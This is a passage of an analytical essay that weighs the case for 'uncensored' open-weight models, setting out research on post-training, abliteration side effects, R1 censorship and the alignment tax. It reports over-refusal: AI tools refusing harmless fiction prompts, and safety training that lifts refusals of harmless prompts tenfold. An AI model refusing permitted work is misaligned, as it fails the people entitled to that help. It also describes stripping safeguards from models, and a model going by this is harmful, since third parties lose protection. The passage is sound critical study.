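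Hartford's premises about legitimate uses and ownership are direct reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. His premise about cultural plurality is a reason to have many models with different values, but every one of them could still refuse something. A model for a religious community might well refuse more than ChatGPT does. Hartford needs the fourth premise to argue that people who want different alignments should start from an unaligned model.

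### Whose values

Many researchers accept a version of the plurality premise, that no single set of values suits every model. In *Scopes of Alignment*, Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue against aligning every model to the same generic values and propose varying alignment with the audience, whether the general public, a small group or a single user. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* finds that censorship varies with the model, the language and the political setting, and calls for ideological diversity among public models.

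Standards for fiction vary too. *HoWToBench* (2026), a test of machine writing, includes a scoring rule that gives a single point to content that is violent or horrifying, or that defames a national leader. Under this rule, a war novel and a political satire would both fail. Someone can want different rules for fiction without wanting anything dangerous.

Hartford wanted to remove biased answers as well as refusals. One of his readers raised a good objection in the comments, asking how he would know which answers were biased and whether he would only be replacing the model's bias with his own. A model without refusals still has some political slant, because it learned from text that people wrote and selected. Hartford could reply that he is offering people a choice of slants, which is a fair defence as long as nobody advertises the result as neutral.

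The premise also leaves out people who are affected by a model but don't use it. Hartford's examples are groups who might want their own model. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, says the question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what drawbacks, and he counts the people it affects as well as its users. For example, if a model helps a man threaten his ex-wife, having her own model doesn't help her.

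### Legitimate requests that models refuse

The complaint about fiction is still partly right. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tested AI tools on designing interactive stories. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts, which its safety system classed as "violative cyber content", and an OpenAI image model refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Some prompts worked on a second attempt, or after the researchers explained that the content was fictitious. The researchers attributed the refusals to filters on the companies' services, so the result is weak evidence about models run at home.

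For the models themselves, the best evidence is about quality. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked models to play 800 characters, divided equally between moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. A judging model then looked for lines that didn't fit the character and graded each lapse from 1 to 5. The score for a portrayal was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

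where D is the total of those grades, M is the worst single grade and T is the number of turns the character speaks. One lapse of grade 4 in a two-turn scene gives 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.9.

Models' portrayals of paragons scored 3.21 on average, and their portrayals of villains scored 2.62. Models often replaced a villain's cunning with crude aggression. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but they didn't compare the same models with and without it, so the cause is uncertain. The average score fell most, by 0.43, between flawed but good characters and egoists, and only another 0.09 between egoists and villains. Since no safety rule forbids writing a selfish character, the weaker portrayals may come from the models' generally agreeable persona.

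*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) raises a similar worry. It explains that its book-writing model started from a base model because assistant training can pull fiction towards explanation and "moral commentary". If this is right, a model with its refusals removed would write the novelist's torture scene, but the torturer might still be unconvincing.

The usual objection is that a model can't verify that someone is a novelist, and that people use stories as a cover for dangerous requests. This objection is stronger against Hartford's bomb example than against his novel example, because a frightening scene doesn't need working instructions, while an accurate explanation of how to build a bomb is as useful to a bomber as to a curious reader. Hartford is right that being curious about bombs differs from building one, but the model has only the request, and both people may type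 the same words.

Some models respond in a way that falls between refusing and complying. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks how to obliterate a city in a board game, and the model offers some strategy but warns that such moves might violate safety policies on promoting violence. The researchers' automatic judge classified this as a normal answer, though a player might see it as a lecture. Hartford's complaint was partly that models argued with him.

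### "It's my computer"

The ownership argument is older than chatbots. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022) tells how Richard Stallman founded the Free Software Foundation after he couldn't repair his printer because he had no way to edit its software.

Many people on r/LocalLLaMA object to refusals. Lee and colleagues found members calling companies' safety filters "paternalistic" and comparing a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut." These members wanted to set their own safety standards. Some used uncensored models for horror stories, others for erotic role-play, which they defended as safer than ordinary pornography. In 26 of the 34 passages the researchers coded under censorship, members argued that models shouldn't be censored. In the other eight, they argued that uncensored models give a truer picture of people. The researchers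 had no code for passages in favour of refusals, though people who like refusals may not have joined those threads.

Owning a computer is a good reason to let someone alter a model on it, but a weaker reason to let them publish the altered model for others to run. It also doesn't oblige a company to supply a model that never refuses.

Owning a tool also doesn't settle what people may do to others with it. Hartford agrees, and ends by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they would be with a knife or a car. But holding someone responsible afterwards may do little for the person they harmed. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes DeepNude, a program that edited photographs of clothed women to make them appear naked. Somebody shared it on the code site GitHub in 2019, and the women in the pictures had no say in whether other people ran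 it. Text models can hurt third parties too, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) is a study of how uncensored ones are used in cybercrime.

### Bad actors and marginal risk

The members Lee and colleagues studied worried little about misuse of fine-tuned models, arguing that there will always be bad actors, with or without open models. One asked, "Does the absence of an LLM prevent people from scamming others?" The codebook is more mixed, with 14 passages coded as seeing high risk and 14 as seeing low risk. But its printed example of high risk is about companies that sell artificial companions and probably harvest their customers' data.

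Many members were more suspicious of safety rules and saw "safety" as a pretext for regulation that would leave AI in the hands of a few large firms. They objected to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required a way to shut models down, because nobody can shut down a copy on a stranger's computer. Some welcomed the release of weights because such copies made later laws harder to enforce. Large firms may well benefit from expensive rules, but the risk could still be real.

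Researchers use "marginal risk" to mean the harm people do with open weights beyond what they could have done without them. Suppose 100 people want to write scam emails, and 90 of them could manage with other tools. The marginal risk is the harm done by the other ten, plus the harm to any extra victims the 90 reach because the model makes their work easier. The bad-actor argument shows that scams would continue without open models, but not that the marginal risk is zero. Critics of open weights also can't simply count every scam that involves an open model as marginal risk.

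Releasing a model's weights is also hard to reverse. A company can withdraw a hosted model, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If it is unsure whether a model is dangerous, it can wait and release the weights later. Hobbyists reply that permanence is part of the appeal, because nobody can change or remove a model they depend on.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Lee and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used open weights to examine how models work, find weaknesses in their safeguards and develop safer ways of fine-tuning them. Open weights also let therapists keep patients' words on their own machines and let novelists choose a model that suits their book. Whether these benefits outweigh the risk depends on the model, since one that can break into a bank's computers is more dangerous than one that can barely write an email.

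### "This genie's out of the bottle"

*Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with eleven men involved in an open-source project for making deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. The project's leaders opposed pornography made without consent but knew that some people used their software to make it. The researchers cite a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without consent.

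Several of the men thought they could do little about how people used the software. The project's licence followed what free-software advocates call Freedom 0, the right to run a program for any purpose. One leader said nothing could be done about this, although he had helped choose the licence. Others compared the software to paint or Photoshop and put the responsibility on the user. Many thought deepfakes were inevitable. "This genie's out of the bottle," one said, and another pointed out that people who had probably used the project to influence an election could have used a rival program.

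Their reason for not building in restrictions was more practical. Anyone could copy the code, remove the restrictions and start a new project without the original's rules, which might make things worse. But one participant thought technical barriers "would stop a lot of people already", because most people who want to make such pornography don't care how the software works and only very good programmers could remove the barriers.

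In practice the leaders did more than their arguments implied. They published a statement against unethical uses, banned people who asked for help with pornography, and refused to give them technical support. These measures make sense only if some people give up when a task gets harder. The leaders acted partly to protect the project's reputation, and their commitment had limits. One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports and kept using those reports to improve the software.

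According to the inevitability argument, the person who made a tool bears no responsibility for it because somebody else would have made it anyway. That prediction may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A getaway driver is still responsible even if the gang could easily have found another. Coraline Ada Ehmke, a critic of such reasoning, asks whether the developers' justifications are "comforting fictions".

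Eleven volunteers from one unusually scrupulous project can't represent open-source developers, let alone people who fine-tune language models. Still, members of r/LocalLLaMA use the same argument about bad actors, and hobbyists who publish models have some of the same options. They can decide what to publish and whom to help, even though they can't control what strangers do with a download.

### Values and mechanisms

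Most of these arguments combine a value with a folk theory, and evidence can settle only the theory.

| Claim | What evidence could settle | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no one true alignment" | Whether a model's answers favour one culture or party | Which limits should apply to everyone |
| "It should write my scene" | How often refusals block harmless requests, and whether they prevent harm | How much inconvenience a prevented crime is worth |
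| "It's my computer" | Whether the output affects other people | How far an owner's freedom extends |
| "Bad actors will do it anyway" | How many would, and at what extra cost | Who is responsible for harm that was likely anyway |
| "You must start from an unaligned model" | Whether people can retrain an aligned model directly | Very little |

A hobbyist may fully understand refusals and still want a model without them, and a safety researcher who explains how training works gives him no reason to change his mind. But the belief that removing refusals makes a model neutral is a factual mistake, which evidence can correct regardless of a hobbyist's views on free speech.

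Hartford's fourth premise is almost entirely about mechanism. The "unaligned" model he wants to start from already follows instructions, so it is aligned in the textbook sense and largely in the sense of doing what its user intends. He wants to leave out the refusals and the slant. This engineering plan makes sense only if people can separate those from the rest of what a model has learned and later add others in their place.

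## The belief that alignment is a removable layer

Hartford's plan depends on a folk theory about what post-training does to a model. Other makers of uncensored models rely on it too. The undated model card for *Qwen 3.8 28B uncensored* includes the sentence "Safety training suppresses the display of capability, not capability itself." Spelled out as an argument, the theory has three premises:

1. A base model is neutral. It has learned language and facts but takes no side.
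2. Post-training adds a separate layer of manners and refusals.
3. Removing the layer gives back the original model.

If all three are true, an uncensored model is the same model minus refusals.

The claim that removing alignment leaves "the original model" makes more sense if that phrase means the chat model before it was uncensored, not the base model. An uncensored chat model still talks like an assistant, so it plainly hasn't reverted to the base model. If the claim is true, the uncensored model should behave like the chat model it came from on every request the chat model would have answered anyway, which people can test.

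The model card is right that a refusal is poor evidence of what a model could have written. But a hobbyist who accepts the card's whole argument has no reason to test anything except whether the refusals have gone.

### How neutral a base model is

A base model is politically neutral in the sense that it has no fixed persona and can continue a socialist pamphlet or a libertarian one. But it gives some continuations a higher probability than others, so its output can favor one side when the prompt leaves the position open.

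Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for such a lean in three families of models with public training data. They had other language models label each document in samples of the data as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most documents had no political content. Among those that did, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every pretraining dataset, with ratios ranging from 1.66 to 2.55.

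The researchers then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements from European voting-advice tools, such as a proposal for free childcare three days a week. Because a model's answer can change with the wording, they phrased each statement in 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each. They grouped the statements into eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and the environment.

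OLMo 3, from the American institute Ai2, was the only model family with public data for every stage of training. Its base model leaned in the same direction as its post-trained versions, which favoured more welfare spending and opposed tighter limits on migration. The lean also matched the training data. Across the eight issues, the correlation between the positions in the main pretraining dataset and the base model's answers was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. For the instruction-tuned model and its tuning data, the correlation was 0.96.

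The OLMo 3 results give some support to hobbyists who blame post-training for a political slant. The instruction-tuning data contained 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, a much stronger skew than in the pretraining data. The base model's lean was weaker on most of the eight issues, and on two it had no statistically significant position. This may be partly because base models often don't answer the question. A correlation across eight issues also can't prove that the data caused the answers. Still, the evidence suggests that removing all of OLMo 3's post-training would reduce the slant without eliminating it.

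### The case for a thin layer

The idea that post-training adds little has a respectable history in research. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in a paper on a model called LIMA. They argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users", or roughly, which of the styles it already knows to use in a chat. Their main evidence was that 1,000 examples were enough to make a base model follow instructions well.

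The hypothesis supports the idea that alignment is a thin layer, but it makes a neutral base model less plausible. If pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge, it probably also supplies many of the model's assumptions about politics, religion and good manners.

Some of the strongest evidence for a layer comes from Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of numbers representing the text so far, h, by a matrix, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers took the base version of Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, and froze everything before that step. They then trained only a correction to the last matrix:

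scores = (W + ΔW)h

The correction, ΔW, was trained to make the base model's probabilities match those of Llama 2's chat version. It could change which words the model chose but not how the model processed the text before choosing them.

The correction was enough to reproduce all of the measured safety gains. On a set of harmful questions, the average harmfulness score of the smaller model's answers fell from 3.84 to 1.00, the same as the chat version's. The correction reproduced only part of the gain in mathematics. The base model solved 3.7% of a set of school problems, the corrected base model 14.0% and the chat version 23.0%. Averaged across two model sizes, the correction recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain on a test of truthful answers.

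On one problem about the price of pastries, for example, the corrected model copied the chat version's manner, starting with "To find the total cost" and working through the items in order. It calculated the cost of each item correctly ($204, $160 and $330) but added them up to $894 instead of $694.

Chen and colleagues also attached a correction of this kind to a model that had lost its safety training. The correction recovered 88% of the alignment effects without lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge. This result gives some support to Hartford's view that people can add alignment as a component.

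The hobbyists' theory is partly right about refusals, at least for Llama 2 and openly harmful questions. Whether the model refuses such a question mostly depends on the first few words of its answer, where the correction matched the chat version almost perfectly. But the experiment shows only that a correction at the last step can imitate the chat version's refusals. The chat version itself may produce them through changes throughout its weights.

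Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the internals of base and post-trained models. They gave a model a true statement, such as that Paris is in France, and a false one, such as that Seattle is in France. Then they copied the model's internal numbers from the true case into the false one, one position at a time, and recorded where this pushed the verdict from false towards true. Those places were almost identical in both kinds of model. For facts about cities in Llama 3.1 8B, another Meta model, the correlation was 0.99.

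This fits the view that a chat model still relies on facts learned in pretraining. The pattern that distinguished true statements from false ones was also similar before and after post-training, while the pattern for refusal changed. But when Du and colleagues copied numbers between the models, those from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, while those from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. They concluded that post-training had kept the old ways of representing facts and developed new ones.

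### Measuring alignment by the length of a program

People have argued over the superficial alignment hypothesis partly because "superficial" is vague. One researcher points to the small number of examples a model needs, another to the small number of weights that have to change, and another to a good prompt that changes no weights at all. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts these on a single scale by using the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task.

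Suppose the task, T, is to solve school mathematics problems, and the target is 90% correct. Without a language model, a program would need to contain everything required to read English and do the sums, so it would be very long. Now let the program use a pretrained model's weights, which the researchers call θ, without counting them towards its length. The remaining difficulty is

C(T | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score on T when it can use θ

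The full notation also includes the target score, since reaching 90% may take a much longer program than reaching 70%. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks that need a very long program without a pretrained model need only a short one with it.

Nobody can calculate the shortest possible program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on its length. The researchers built three kinds of program. One kind contained a prompt, another contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them when it ran, and the third contained a finished adapter. Each program's length was the size of its script plus any data it carried, excluding standard software libraries.

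The programs were surprisingly short. Without help, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much storage as a hundred words of plain text, raised the score of the largest model, OLMo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph, raised it to 78.4%. Short programs also did well on translation from English to French. The models needed programs of a little over a megabyte to get the best scores on a test of following instructions.

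Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained OLMo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score in mathematics and one of about three megabytes to reach its best score on instructions. Programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to the post-trained version, because post-training had already produced nearly all the improvement that longer programs gave the pretrained model.

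This finding is good evidence for the hypothesis, but it counts against describing post-training as a layer of manners, because post-training made the ability to solve mathematics problems much easier to reach. For a smaller model, SmolLM3, it also raised the best score the researchers could get, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Part of the improvement may come from practice, because the post-training data for both models included the training examples for these two tests.

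The results also cover less than the word "alignment" suggests. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the results don't show how much information it takes to give a model a set of values or to remove one.

### Why a small change need not be a separate part

The weakest step in the argument is the one from "a small change is enough" to "the change is a separate part". The instruction "Rewrite this novel in the first person" can be very short because the editor already knows English and has the novel, but following it changes sentences on every page. Nobody could recover the original by cutting the first person out of the new version, because it isn't a separate part of the book. Similarly, C(T | θ) can be small because θ supplies nearly everything, and the program may still alter the model's behaviour throughout.

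People can weaken a model's refusals with small edits to its weights. This shows that refusals are fragile. To show that they are also separable from the model's other behavior, someone would have to find that the edits changed nothing else.

Measurements of model weights fit poorly with the idea of a removable layer. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and preference training. Only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed, but they were spread across nearly every layer and matrix rather than gathered in a compact part that a hobbyist might find and remove. The changes to each matrix were also nearly full rank, whereas an adapter's changes are restricted to a low rank. Instruction tuning, by contrast, changed at least 85% of the weights.

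Even the low figure for reinforcement learning is partly a result of rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive an update at each step of training. Most updates are too small to appear in the 16-bit format that models commonly use, which can't record a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, the smallest change it can record is about 0.00008, while a typical update is about 0.000003. The training software keeps a more precise copy in which the updates add up, and a few eventually become large enough to appear in the 16-bit version. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that more than 99.4% of the weights changed in the precise copy of one model.

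A downloaded model runs on the rounded weights, so changes lost in rounding don't affect what it does, but they do show that training wasn't confined to a small set of weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the sets of weights changed in separate training runs overlapped more than chance would predict. Someone who believes alignment is a removable layer could fairly cite this. But the overlap may occur because small weights need a smaller change to survive rounding, which makes them more likely to show a change in any run.

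A hobbyist who has both the base model and the chat model can recover the base exactly by discarding the chat model. This removes the refusals along with everything else that post-training did, including the ability to hold a conversation. The hobbyist wants to keep most of post-training and remove one part of it. Finding out whether that is possible requires testing how the edited model behaves, because distances between weights can't show it.

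### Stock picks from a model without refusals

Fafuła, an independent researcher, ran such a test on a subject where refusals shouldn't matter. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), he asked models to predict whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the coming week. He chose this task because it is close to a coin toss. No model was likely to be good at it, so a steady difference between two models would reflect an inclination rather than skill.

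He used two chat models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, and a version of each that huihui-ai had edited to remove refusals. Each model played the research director of a fund. It read a fixed set of analysts' notes and a debate about one company, then gave its prediction, its confidence, the main risks and a one-sentence "confession" of what might be wrong with its decision. Each model made five predictions for each company each week, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks, for a total of 5,400 predictions per model and 21,600 in all.

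The two unedited models never refused in their 10,800 predictions. If the edits had removed only refusals, the edited models should have made much the same predictions, but they were more optimistic. The edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0). The difference for Qwen was 7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7).

Warsaw shares mostly rose over the period, but both models in each pair read the same notes about the same market. The gap appeared both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell, and in each pair the edited model was more optimistic in 16 of the 18 weeks. This is the most secure of Fafuła's results because he registered the prediction before collecting the data.

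On a scale from 0 to 1, the edited Qwen's average stated confidence rose by 0.109 and the edited Gemma's fell by 0.008. Fafuła argues that this rules out the simple explanation that a model without refusals just speaks more freely, because removing refusals should then raise confidence in both families. The Gemma change is tiny, however, even though its confidence interval excludes zero. The firmer conclusion is that the same kind of edit had a large effect on Qwen's average confidence and almost none on Gemma's.

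The edits also changed the models in other ways, none of which made them better investors. Both edited models wrote longer confessions that contained fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertain" and more phrases beginning with "although" or "but". The original Qwen chose the shortest time horizon, one week, about 95% of the time, while the edited one chose it about 55% of the time.

One registered prediction failed. Fafuła expected the edited models to report very low confidence (0.45 or less) less often than the originals, but such answers made up at most 0.2% of any model's total. Gemma gave none in either version, and Qwen's share fell by only 0.15 percentage points. When he tried a cut-off of 0.60 after seeing the data, Gemma's share of low-confidence answers rose from 16% in the original to 30% in the edited version, the opposite of what he had predicted. He also presents his findings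 about wording as exploratory, because he fixed his list of words that express doubt only afterwards, not in advance as he had promised.

The study covers one task, in Polish, with models playing a single role, and all the edits came from one editor whose method isn't fully public. The optimism could be part of a general cheerfulness that has nothing to do with shares. Fafuła also didn't compare the edits with others of similar size that didn't affect refusals. Perhaps almost any change to the weights would have shifted the predictions, in which case optimism has no special connection with refusal. The explanation matters much more to a researcher studying the effect than to a hobbyist, whose uncensored model makes different decisions either way.

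Fafuła nearly reported a false result because the edited Gemma came with an out-of-date template, the file that arranges the system prompt and messages before they reach the model. The template garbled the instructions, so he discarded that run and repeated it with the original template. A hobbyist who compares two downloads without checking their templates could easily blame the weights for a formatting error.

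These results also complicate the advice on the *Qwen 3.8 28B uncensored* card, which recommends testing the uncensored model alongside its original as a controlled pair. The comparison is a good idea, but if the edit has changed other things as well, a difference between the two models can't be attributed entirely to the missing refusals.

### What a filter can and can't explain

Lin describes the belief as the view that fine-tuning and RLHF are "just superficial filters on a neutral core," and he disagrees with it. He argues that post-training produces a different model rather than hiding the old one, which fits the measurements of changed weights. He also argues that the model was never neutral, because pretraining reflects the norms and omissions of its data. The evidence from OLMo 3 supports this second point.

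He concedes that filters outside the model are removable. DeepSeek-R1, his main example, had restrictions both in its weights and in the official app's filters, so a sensible person could understandably come to believe that alignment is a removable layer.

In January 2025, Fortune (2025) asked the hosted version of R1 about the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang. The chatbot typed out paragraphs about human rights violations, then abruptly replaced them with a stock message suggesting another subject. A viewer could reasonably, and correctly, conclude that the model would have answered and that something else in the hosted product had stopped it. But they would be wrong to expect the downloaded weights to be free of restrictions.

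Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied the restrictions that remain when people run R1 privately. They collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 wouldn't answer properly, after removing any that three American models treated as unsafe. On these questions R1 skipped its usual written reasoning. It openly refused in 2.7% of cases and gave a stock statement of the Chinese government's position in the other 97.3%. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it said that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times.

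Such an answer isn't a refusal, so a version of R1 that never refused could still give it. The percentages describe only the questions that Naseh and colleagues selected, not R1's general rate of censorship. Still, a hobbyist who measured success by counting refusals would miss nearly all the restricted answers in this collection.

Their method also left out answers in which R1 did reason first. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the 99 topics on which R1 most often withheld information, and found that the model's reasoning usually mentioned more of the sensitive keywords than its final answer did. Reasoning is often longer than the answer, so length may explain some of that gap. But where R1 worked through a sensitive fact and then left it out of its answer, the weights plainly contained both the fact and the tendency to omit it.

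People have had some success changing that habit. The search company Perplexity released a retrained version of R1, and *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested a 70-billion-weight model from that effort with an automated search for topics it would refuse. The model did well, but the same search on a quantized copy, whose weights had been rounded, found refusals that followed the Chinese government's line. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is hard to explain if the retraining had simply removed a layer, because rounding the remaining weights couldn't have put it back. The retraining may instead have outweighed the old behaviour without erasing it.

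Lin concludes that R1's censorship is "neither a thin detachable mask on a neutral core nor an immutable essence." Hobbyists who say that people can edit part of it are correct. A short replacement for the folk theory should say that post-training changes the same weights that hold what a model knows. It should add that people can edit out many of the model's refusals, but the result is a new model that may differ from the old one in ways they haven't tested.

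## The belief that safety training makes models less capable

Some people who remove a model's refusals expect the edited model to be more intelligent too. They think safety training damaged the original and often call the damage a "lobotomy", after the discredited brain surgery. Users of commercial chatbots use the same word when answers seem to get worse after an update.

The theory combines two claims, that safety training lowers a model's ability and that undoing the training restores it. The lobotomy metaphor fits only the first claim, because a lobotomy can't be undone. If training had destroyed a model's ability to do algebra, removing its refusals wouldn't restore that ability. The *Qwen 3.8 28B uncensored* model card has a more consistent version, in which training keeps a model from showing an ability it still has. If so, an uncensored model should score higher than its original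 on ordinary tests, and researchers have checked this.

### What a user may be noticing

People who complain that a model has declined are often vague about what got worse. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit reactions to new models, paraphrases one user who had valued GPT-4o's critiques of fiction because it noticed symbolism and irony unprompted. The user now found the depth "just gone". Another user complained that safety updates were blocking conversations they had been having for months. *Technically Love* (2026) describes users of companion chatbots who blamed shorter, shallower replies on model updates or tighter censorship, though they knew little about what the companies had changed.

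A decline of this kind can have at least five causes, and each calls for a different check.

| What changed | What the user sees | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Wrong answers to problems the model used to solve, however the user asks | Give both versions the same problems in several wordings |
| Refusals | The model declines, or does only part of the task | Count refusals separately from wrong answers |
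| Style | Shorter, blander or more formal answers | Ask for the old length and tone |
| Serving setup | Worse answers from the same weights | Keep the precision, thinking time and system prompt fixed |
| Expectations | Faults that were there from the start | Repeat old prompts and compare the saved answers |

Hobbyists can run these checks more easily than ChatGPT users can, provided they use the same template and level of rounding for both versions.

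Counting complaints doesn't reveal the cause either. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) compared early and late posts on the main Reddit forum for ChatGPT. Posts expressing frustration with product updates rose from 2.4% to 7.8% of the total, and complaints about getting direct or unfiltered answers rose from 1.7% to 2.8%. But the share of posts using "dumb" or a similar word stayed at about 1%.

### The alignment tax

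Researchers call a loss of ability caused by alignment an "alignment tax". Askell, Bai and colleagues made an early attempt to measure one in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They tested models from the AI company Anthropic with and without a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt made small models worse at writing computer programs, apparently by confusing them, but it made the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion weights, noticeably better. It also caused a small loss on a test of predicting missing words, which didn't depend much on model size.

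A prompt is a mild form of alignment, and Askell and colleagues warned that stronger methods might reduce capability more. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, scored lower on tests of reading comprehension, common-sense sentence completion and translation from French after they trained it with RLHF. They greatly reduced these losses by mixing in some of the original next-word training, and human raters liked the resulting answers just as much.

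Human raters preferred the largest retrained model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred a retrained model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. So alignment lowered some test scores but made the model far more useful to most people. The training mostly taught the model to follow instructions, so the lower scores can't be attributed to refusals in particular.

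### Safety training on reasoning models

The best recent evidence for the lobotomy theory comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model trained from a Qwen chat model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, going through the set five times. They used two sets of responses, one with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a flat refusal, and the other with long reasoning. They tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and broader mathematics problems (MATH-500).

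| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.70% |
| Reasoning model | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.40% |
| After short refusals | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.80% |
| After long-reasoning examples | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.80% |

Training on the short refusals nearly halved the model's average score and left it worse at these tests than the chat model its makers had started from. Its correct answers on the 30 AIME problems fell from 12 to 4. A hobbyist would be right to cite this result as proof that safety training can damage a model.

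But the damage may have little to do with safety. The short examples could have trained the model to cut its reasoning short, which would hurt it in mathematics whatever the examples were about. The main comparison can't separate the two explanations because it has no control model trained on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short reasoning. The model lost 7.09 points when trained on the long-reasoning examples, compared with 30.91 on the short ones. This suggests that the form of the examples matters a good deal, although the long ones also left the model much less safe.

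The loss in capability also depended on the model. A DeepSeek model lost only 1.01 points on GPQA after training on the long-reasoning examples. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples, so they resembled the trained model's usual output. The training also improved safety only a little, reducing the model's rate of harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%.

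### Safety training with little or no loss

Later work shows that a large loss is avoidable. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models on safety and on ordinary problems at the same time, and corrected the safety updates whenever they conflicted with reasoning. At each step, the software calculates one direction in which to change the weights for safety, s, and another for reasoning, r. If the two point in broadly opposite directions, it removes the part of s that opposes r:

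s′ = s − (min(0, s · r) / |r|²) r

Here s · r is the sum of the products of the matching entries, and it is negative when the directions conflict. In a model with only two weights, if r is (1, 0), reasoning improves when the first weight rises. If s is (−1, 2), safety training would lower the first weight and raise the second. Then s · r is −1 and |r|² is 1, so s′ is (0, 2). The adjusted safety update still raises the second weight but no longer changes the first. This protection is approximate, because the calculation is accurate only for small steps, and it extends only to abilities that the reasoning problems cover.

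The safety method changed average scores across five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge by less than one point. The average fell from 65.50 to 64.82 for a model with 7 billion weights and rose from 73.35 to 73.84 for one with 14 billion. Other safety methods in the same comparison lowered the larger model's score by 0.77 to 8.99 points. The smaller model lost about six points on one programming test, which small gains elsewhere partly offset.

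Refusals rose sharply, though. The original 7-billion-weight model refused 4.67% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, while the trained version refused 47.67%. This trained version can be matched to the reasoning results by its safety scores. Extra training on harmless prompts brought the rate down to 22.33%, still almost five times the original. A user of either trained version could easily conclude from the refusals that safety training had made the model stupid, even though its reasoning scores had barely changed.

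Developers can also work on alignment earlier, during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities from adding synthetic documents to a model's existing training data. The effect of making a model safer on its capabilities varies, so a measurement of one method on one model is weak evidence about other methods or models.

### Whether removing refusals restores intelligence

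If safety training hides a model's intelligence, removing its refusals should reveal it. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compared six models with copies edited to remove refusals, using 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It also tested copies with a control edit that didn't target refusals.

| Model | Original score | Change in points after removing refusals | Change in points after control edit |
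|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4% | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | −0.2 | +0.5 |
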